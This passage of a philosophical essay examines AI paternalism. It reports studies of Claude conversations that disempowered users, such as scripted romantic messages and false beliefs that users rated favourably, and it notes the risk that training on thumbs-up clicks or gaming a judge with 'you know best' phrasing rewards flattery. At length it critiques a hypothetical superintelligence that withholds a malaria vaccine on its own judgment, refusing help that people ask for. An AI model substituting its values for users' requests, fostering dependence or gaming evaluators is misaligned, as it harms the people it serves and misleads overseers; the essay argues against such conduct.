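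These models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Newer models will not necessarily do better. The most recent models in the study asked far more clarifying questions than their predecessors, but Claude's score on social boundaries fell from about 90% in several earlier versions to between 12% and 24% in the Claude 4 models.

Some of the scoring is debatable. A man who is too stressed to choose between two jobs may want a straight opinion, as he would from a friend, but an assistant that gives him one scores lower on the test. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about what supports agency, and they don't want developers to treat the scores as targets. When they asked 468 people to score some of the replies, the AI judge's scores matched the average human score more closely than individual people's scores did, but the agreement was only moderate.

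The tests also stop after one reply, which may make the assistants look better than they are. *SafeTutors* (2026) evaluated 11 models, mostly small ones, as tutors in maths and science. Its measure of harm to pupils' learning averaged 17.7% for single replies and 77.8% in longer conversations.

### Conversations that people liked at the time

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations between Claude and its users, from one week in December 2025, for their potential to disempower the user. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

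Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked, estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

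In the conversations about actions, Claude often wrote complete messages for people to send to partners or relatives. For one group of users, it wrote romantic messages, chose the emojis, and told them to wait three or four hours before sending. Some people who sent such messages regretted it immediately and felt that "it wasn't me", though they had usually asked Claude to write the messages.

Users could click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but users who seemed to have taken on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

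The first two groups show why a test of reflection might be better than a test of immediate satisfaction, but the third shows that asking people later isn't enough. If Claude has convinced a man that his neighbours are spying on him, he will still endorse the conversation on reflection. For the test to work, he would have to reflect without the false belief, so the assistant must predict what he would think if he knew better. Yudkowsky's extrapolation relies on the same kind of prediction.

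Sharma and colleagues could not follow people after a conversation ended, so they mostly measured the risk of harm rather than harm itself. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether Claude had changed or people had become more willing to discuss personal problems.

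### Condescension and competition

If an accountant asks for a spreadsheet formula and the assistant asks her what she thinks the first step might be, she has good reason to feel patronised, as Wiblin did when he heard about the shoelaces. A pupil has less reason, because she is at school to learn and her teachers are entitled to set the exercises. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that even a clarifying question can annoy an experienced user who knows her request is ambiguous and would rather have the assistant's best guess.

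Sharma and colleagues say that an AI risks disempowering people if it substitutes its own values for theirs, even if it means well. That would presumably apply to an assistant that decided the accountant ought to value learning. The assistant could avoid most of the problem by asking her once whether she wants to learn or just wants the formula, and remembering her answer.

The AI judge that Sharma and colleagues used in a separate test sometimes gave different verdicts on two replies with identical advice, because one added something like "but you know best". A company that trained its assistant to score well with such a judge might get one that was more polite but still ran people's lives as much as before.

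A company can lose customers if its chatbot holds back answers. The Turkish pupils had to use the tutor they were given in class, but a pupil at home who wants the answer can easily open another chatbot. If companies train their models on thumbs-up clicks, the models may learn to give more of the scripts and verdicts that people like at the time. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that incentives may explain why newer Claude models stopped refusing close relationships. Some companion apps already try to make users feel guilty about leaving.

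It is less clear how strong this pressure is in practice. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies roughly as people would and helps train an assistant. They had it pick the best of up to 32 replies to messages designed to tempt Claude into taking over. The replies it picked were about as disempowering as those picked without it, so it did little to push Claude toward or away from disempowering replies.

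Customers don't always want the most help. Most of the programmers in Ellis's trial preferred the assistant that stopped sooner, and a school that buys a tutor presumably cares more about exam results than about how much pupils enjoy getting answers. Anthropic published the studies of programmers and conversations, though neither makes its product look good.

### If nobody will need the skill

The usual argument for tutors holding back answers is that pupils will one day have to work without a tutor. Bastani and colleagues add that people must be able to check AI because it makes mistakes, and Shen and Tamkin worry about the skills needed to supervise it. These reasons would matter little if a superintelligence were always available and made no mistakes that a person could catch. The ability measured by the Turkish exam would then have no practical use.

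Sharma and colleagues think losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it. A sailor who has forgotten how to steer by the stars can still go where she wants if she has satellite navigation. By that standard, people could probably forget long division without being disempowered, but they could not lose the ability to tell whether an argument makes sense. Someone without that ability would have no way of knowing whether the machine was serving her values or replacing them.

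Some restraint would be worthwhile even if no skill depended on it. A wife wants her husband's apology to come from him, and a friend who asks someone for a wedding speech wants that person to write it. So even a machine that could write perfect apologies would have reason to ask the husband what he was sorry for and let him find the words.

The tutor would have less reason to make his daughter work out her own fractions. She might enjoy doing so and ask for hints, as people do with crosswords. But if she just wanted the answer, it could no longer truthfully tell her that she would need fractions one day.

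## The cure that is withheld: is restraint itself paternalism?

Nobody dies when a tutor withholds the answer to a sum, but people could die if a superintelligence withholds a cure. Suppose a superintelligence could produce a malaria vaccine today that gives lifelong protection in a single dose. It predicts that human scientists will develop the same vaccine in ten years without its help. It decides to wait because it thinks people will be better off if they develop it themselves.

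The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Malaria* (2025) describes the disease as preventable and curable, but drugs and mosquito nets don't reach everyone in time. According to WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025), malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, or one every 52 seconds. WHO's African Region had 579,000 of those deaths, and three quarters of them were children under five. At the 2024 rate, 6.1 million people would die during the ten-year wait, including more than four million children under five.

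The total could be lower, at about 4 million deaths, if deaths fell by a tenth every year. But malaria killed more people in 2024 than in 2015. WHO also reports partial resistance to a main component of current treatments in four African countries and suspects it in four more. An AI that held back on malaria would presumably hold back on other diseases too. HIV-related causes killed another 570,000 people in 2025, according to WHO (2026).

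One could try to justify the wait by adding up its benefits. If each death takes away 50 years of life, the wait takes away about 305 million years, or two weeks for each of the eight billion people alive. The benefits would equal this loss if living in a world where humans had beaten malaria were worth two more weeks of life to each person.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known counterexample to this sort of arithmetic in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A technician is trapped in a television transmitter and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that a huge number of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer has nearly as much to lose as he does. A child with malaria has a stronger claim than the technician, whose life is not in danger.

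### Whose good is it for?

Suppose Amina, who lives in Niger, asks the machine to vaccinate her three-year-old son. It understands her perfectly and could do it without giving anything up. It refuses because it acts on its own view of what is good for people instead of on what they ask for. The humanoids treated Underhill the same way, except that they valued safety above everything and this machine values achievement.

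The machine is paternalistic toward the scientists. Wanjiru, who has studied the malaria parasite for twenty years, would gladly give up the discovery to save the children. The machine withholds the cure for her own good, without her consent.

The machine does something worse to Amina's son. If he dies next year, he gets nothing from a discovery Wanjiru makes in nine years. The machine has sacrificed him for the good of other people, and its choice can't even be defended as being in his interests. Like most of the others who would die, he is also too young to consent to the wait.

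### Three replies

A defender of the machine might say that it doesn't interfere with anyone. It didn't create the parasite, and it leaves Amina as free as she was before anyone built it. Most people think killing someone is worse than letting them die.

However, a refusal can be paternalistic too, as philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000. The difference between killing and letting die excuses people mainly when helping would require a large sacrifice, and making the vaccine would require none from the machine. The machine also couldn't maintain the ten-year wait just by standing back. If a company built another AI that was willing to make the vaccine, the first machine would have to intervene or give up on the wait.

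Another reply is that people would agree to the wait if they thought about it properly. *Free to Optimize* describes a desire "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent" as part of human morality, and says a friendly AI has to respect it. A machine that held back out of respect for that desire would be doing what people wanted, so it would not be paternalistic.

But someone may want to make her own fortune without wanting her son to wait for a vaccine. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill allowed that you may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The machine has plenty of time to explain its reasons to Amina, and she would presumably still ask for the vaccine. People who lived through the ten years might say afterwards that the wait had been worth it, but a survey of them would leave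 out everyone who had died waiting.

The best reply is that the machine should rescue people from emergencies but leave them their projects. Yudkowsky takes this view himself. He says he wouldn't care who cured cancer, and in *Amputation of Destiny* he writes that when people need rescue, "you rescue them as fast as possible, and then you're done". He compares rescue to a condition that is either met or not. Once nobody has malaria, it makes no difference to the patients how that came about, whereas a novelist would not be satisfied to find that somebody else had finished her novel.

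On this view, the machine should release the vaccine today, so the objection does not apply to Yudkowsky's own position, at least in this case.

### Where rescue ends

It is harder to say what else counts as a rescue. Someone with a burst appendix needs one and someone stuck on a crossword doesn't, but chronic back pain, infertility, illiteracy and years of loneliness fall somewhere in between. Yudkowsky wants to abolish ageing, which kills far more people than malaria does, so his exception must cover a lot.

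One possible test is whether the person with the problem would lose anything she cares about if it went away. Amina's son would lose nothing. A man learning to read at 50 might lose some pride if he woke up literate, but many such men would happily accept that loss. A couple in a troubled marriage might want to understand each other better, not just wake up in love. The test works reasonably well for such people because they can answer for themselves.

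Putting rescues first works less well when the rescue is also the work that gives someone else's life purpose. Amina's son needs a vaccine, and developing vaccines gives Wanjiru's life its purpose. If rescues come first, she loses that purpose, and most doctors, firefighters, crop scientists and engineers who make bridges safer lose theirs. The hospital pharmacist was already in this position. A machine that carried out every rescue could still leave people art, sport, pure mathematics and each other's company, but it would take over much of the work that makes people feel needed.

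As a compromise, the machine could deliver nets and existing drugs to everyone and leave the vaccine to Wanjiru. That would save many of the children. According to WHO, only 47% of the people at risk of malaria in sub-Saharan Africa slept under a treated net in 2024, and the world spent $3.9 billion on fighting the disease that year, compared with a target of $9.3 billion for 2025. Wanjiru would still make a real discovery, but her work can have its full importance only if children will die without it. The better the machine did its part, the fewer lives her vaccine would save, and if nobody died of malaria any more, she would be working on something closer to a puzzle.

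### The same defence of God

Religious thinkers have argued for centuries about why a good God permits suffering he could end, such as malaria. An attempt to explain this is called a theodicy. Yudkowsky raises the problem in *Amputation of Destiny* when he complains that C. S. Lewis never explains why Aslan left Narnia to the Witch's endless winter for a hundred years. He thinks Christianity has the same flaw.

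The philosopher John Hick offered one of the best-known theodicies in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He argued that God made people immature and put them in a world where they could become good through their own efforts, a process he called soul-making. Hick imagined a world in which nobody could come to harm. A knife would turn to paper before it cut anyone, and a climber who fell would float gently to the ground. In such a world, he said, courage and generosity would have no point. He thought critics who expected God to make people comfortable were picturing God as someone who builds a cage for a pet.

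Richard Swinburne, another philosopher of religion, puts more weight on responsibility. In *The Existence of God* (1979), he argues that a generous God would let people make a serious difference to one another, for better or worse. If God prevented every serious harm, people would have only minor decisions to make. Diseases give them the chance to look after the sick and search for cures, or to do neither. Swinburne also thinks it is good for people to be of use, even through suffering they didn't choose. By that reasoning, Amina's son is needed too, since Wanjiru could not save children if none were sick.

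The standard objection to Hick is that much suffering improves nobody. A baby who dies of malaria at four months has no time to develop courage. In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and takes days to die, with nobody there to learn compassion from it. Hick answered that people must go on developing after death, and that suffering has to look pointless, because nobody would pity or help victims whose suffering was visibly doing them good.

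Others object that no amount of moral growth could justify the suffering. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan says that he wouldn't accept a future of perfect harmony if it depended on the torture of one child. Swinburne replies that God has some right to let one person suffer for the benefit of others, as parents have some right to ask one child to give something up for another. But he adds that this right is limited, and that each person's life must be good on the whole, if necessary through a life after death.

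In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a world that runs on simple mathematical rules, where whatever follows from the rules happens, however terrible. He thinks we live in a world like that. Nothing in physics keeps a child's illness within what she can bear or stops humanity from dying out, so people have to protect themselves. If he is right, nobody has ever decided that children should die of malaria, and a machine that could end the disease but waited would be the first to decide it.

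### Is the machine's excuse as good as God's?

The machine is mostly in a worse position than God to justify withholding the cure. It can't promise Amina's son a life after death to make up for the one he loses. It also can't claim a parent's rights over him, since people made the machine and not the other way round.

Some believers say that God has reasons we can't expect to understand. A superintelligence could say the same, and it might be true. But people who accepted this couldn't tell a wise machine from one with a mistake in its instructions, like the humanoids, who were also sure of their reasons.

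Hick's and Swinburne's arguments also require that even God couldn't provide the same goods without the suffering. Yudkowsky regards fun theory as an answer to theodicy because he thinks someone who cared about freedom, responsibility and self-reliance could design a world with more of all three, and far less misery, than ours. A machine with the goal of developing people's courage could leave them mountains to climb. Swinburne could rightly reply that climbing a mountain is a less serious responsibility than saving a child, but it's doubtful that anyone is entitled to a responsibility that requires a child to be in danger.

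If ten years of human effort were worth 6.1 million lives, it would also follow that a lucky breakthrough by Wanjiru next spring would be bad news, which nobody would believe. A defender could say that the value lies in people making the discovery, however long it takes, but then the machine should help them make it sooner. It could give Wanjiru one hint and save five years, or a hundred hints and save nearly all ten. But with a hundred hints, she would be like a pupil who writes down the last line of a proof after the teacher has dictated the rest.

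The machine does have two advantages over God. It didn't create the parasite, so it has only its delay to justify. It can also ask people openly what they want and do as they say.

### Tying yourself to the mast

Some people would ask the machine in advance to refuse them. They could bind themselves much more strictly than a pupil who uses a study mode he can switch off. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Today, a gambler can put his name on a list that obliges casinos to turn him away. Neither arrangement is paternalistic, because both men consented.

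Bostrom's zones without rescue would let people do this on a larger scale. In his review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls them "utopia-free zones" and imagines a climber in one of them lying in a crevasse, shouting that she regrets her choice and wants someone to save her. He suggests she could agree on a safe word beforehand, and asks whether the law should allow zones without one.

A safe word would save her life but defeat the purpose of the zone. Without one, the machine has to do nothing while it listens to her beg.

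The machine could say that it was keeping its promise, as Odysseus's crew kept theirs, but the crew's reasons for ignoring Odysseus are reasons for listening to the climber. The Sirens' song had confused Odysseus, and obeying him would have killed him. The climber is thinking clearly, perhaps for the first time since she signed up, and she will die if the machine doesn't obey her. One could answer that she knew she would feel this way and consented anyway. That answer is serious if she had seen other people die in the zone, but weak if she was 19 and had never lived anywhere dangerous.

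People would also lose much more by facing real danger in a solved world. Suppose that one climber in a hundred dies. Someone with 50 years left to live loses six months on average by climbing, whereas someone with 10,000 years left loses a century. In a gentler zone, climbers might be rescued whenever they asked, but never allowed back on that mountain, and their broken bones would be left to heal at the normal speed. Climbers would then still have something to lose, but nobody would have to ignore a dying woman.

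Alexander wonders whether whole communities might live this way, like the Amish, doing heavy farm work and going hungry if the corn fails. Adults could choose such a life and leave when they had had enough, but their children would not have chosen it. Courts in many countries let parents bring up a child in a strict religion but will order a blood transfusion that the parents refuse on religious grounds. A machine could follow the same rule and vaccinate a child in a village that had renounced its help. Wanjiru can ask the machine to withhold the answer from her, but that doesn't entitle her to have it withhold the vaccine from Amina's son, so self-binding can't justify the ten-year wait.

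### When everyone else accepts help

Self-binding is more promising for people's own projects, but it doesn't do much for someone who wants other people to need her, like the pharmacist whose father no longer needed a lift.

Suppose ten neighbours give one another lifts, so that each has one driver and one passenger. A ride in a driverless car is worth 2 points more to the passenger than a neighbour's lift, but a driver who loses his passenger loses 3 points because he liked being useful. Anyone who switches to the driverless car gains 2 points, and his former driver loses 3. If all ten switch, each is one point worse off than before, although each made a sensible choice. Someone who refuses to switch while the others do is 3 points worse off than before, instead of one.

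The ten neighbours could all gain by agreeing to keep driving one another. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* recommends a similar agreement on a larger scale, which it calls collective self-limitation. Communities would decide democratically how much is enough, instead of letting technology determine what people want. The paper also draws on the social critic Ivan Illich, who warned in the 1970s that some tools create "radical monopolies". His best-known example was the car. Once a city has spread out to suit drivers, someone who would rather walk can no longer reach the shops on foot.

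The argument depends on the numbers, though. If the driverless car were worth 4 points more than a neighbour's lift, everyone would be better off after switching, and an agreement not to switch would hurt them all. Limits therefore make most sense when the machine adds a little convenience but replaces valuable human contact. The research on older people doesn't show how much being needed is worth, so a community would have to guess. A vaccine clearly shouldn't be withheld, because a child's life matters far more than a driver's pleasure in being useful.

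*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* also argues for limits because unlimited pleasure-seeking can leave people unable to enjoy anything, so abundance might make them worse off. The Swedish lottery winners don't bear this out, since they were still more satisfied years later, but none of them had close to unlimited wealth.

The paper favors having AI do the dangerous and monotonous jobs and leaving people the ones they find meaningful, including research and caregiving. Taken literally, that would leave the work on the malaria vaccine to Wanjiru. This can't be the intended meaning, because the paper also supports using AI to speed up scientific discovery. But a law that protected meaningful work would need an exception for work that somebody's life depended on, and that exception would again cover most of medicine.

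### People who want the help

Any collective limit also binds people who voted against it. A man who can't wash himself might much prefer a machine's help to his sister's, even if she likes being needed. If the town bans the machine, it protects her sense of purpose by keeping him dependent on her. Being needed requires somebody who needs something, and the people with the greatest needs are often a minority.

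Societies already accept some limits of this kind. Most shops in Germany close on Sundays, which inconveniences shoppers but gives shop workers and their friends a day off together. The law exempts emergency pharmacies. A town could similarly limit driverless cars, with exemptions for anyone who had a pressing reason to use one, and people who disliked the rule could vote to repeal it or move away.

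The main advantage of a collective limit over a machine's own decision to hold back is that people can repeal it. A machine that carries out a rule people can change acts more like a civil servant than a guardian. Alexander suggests that deciding such questions could itself give people something important to do, since politics would remain even after every material problem had gone. But the machine would have to stay out of the campaign, since it could presumably out-argue anyone, as the Culture's Minds could.

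But voting doesn't make every limit fair. Roughly one person in seven lives in WHO's African Region, where 95% of malaria deaths occur. If the rest of the world voted to leave the vaccine to human scientists, the decision would be democratic, but Amina would have every reason to ignore it if she could.

### Deciding by doing nothing

Even a machine that wanted no influence over people would still have some. Before anyone built it, when malaria would end depended on scientists, governments, mosquitoes and luck. Now it also depends on how long the machine is willing to wait. If it had predicted that Wanjiru's team would need forty years instead of ten, it might have released the vaccine itself. If so, her success is like Nadia's million, which the AI barely helped with but would have ensured in any case.

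The dialogue in *Free to Optimize* suggests that an AI would interfere less if it predicted the results of its help in less detail. An AI could similarly choose not to forecast who will make which discovery, and leave people's projects alone as a general rule. It would then have less control over whose work succeeded. That seems a good way to treat novels, marriages and bakeries, where it matters a great deal to people that nobody has settled the outcome.

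Withholding a vaccine so that people can find it themselves is a bad way to treat malaria, because children would die during the wait. A machine that chose not to count those deaths would still have allowed them. It can't restore the situation before it was built, because it can now end the disease at any time. If Wanjiru found the vaccine after ten years, she would eventually learn that the machine could have given it to her at the start, and she might find it very hard to be proud.
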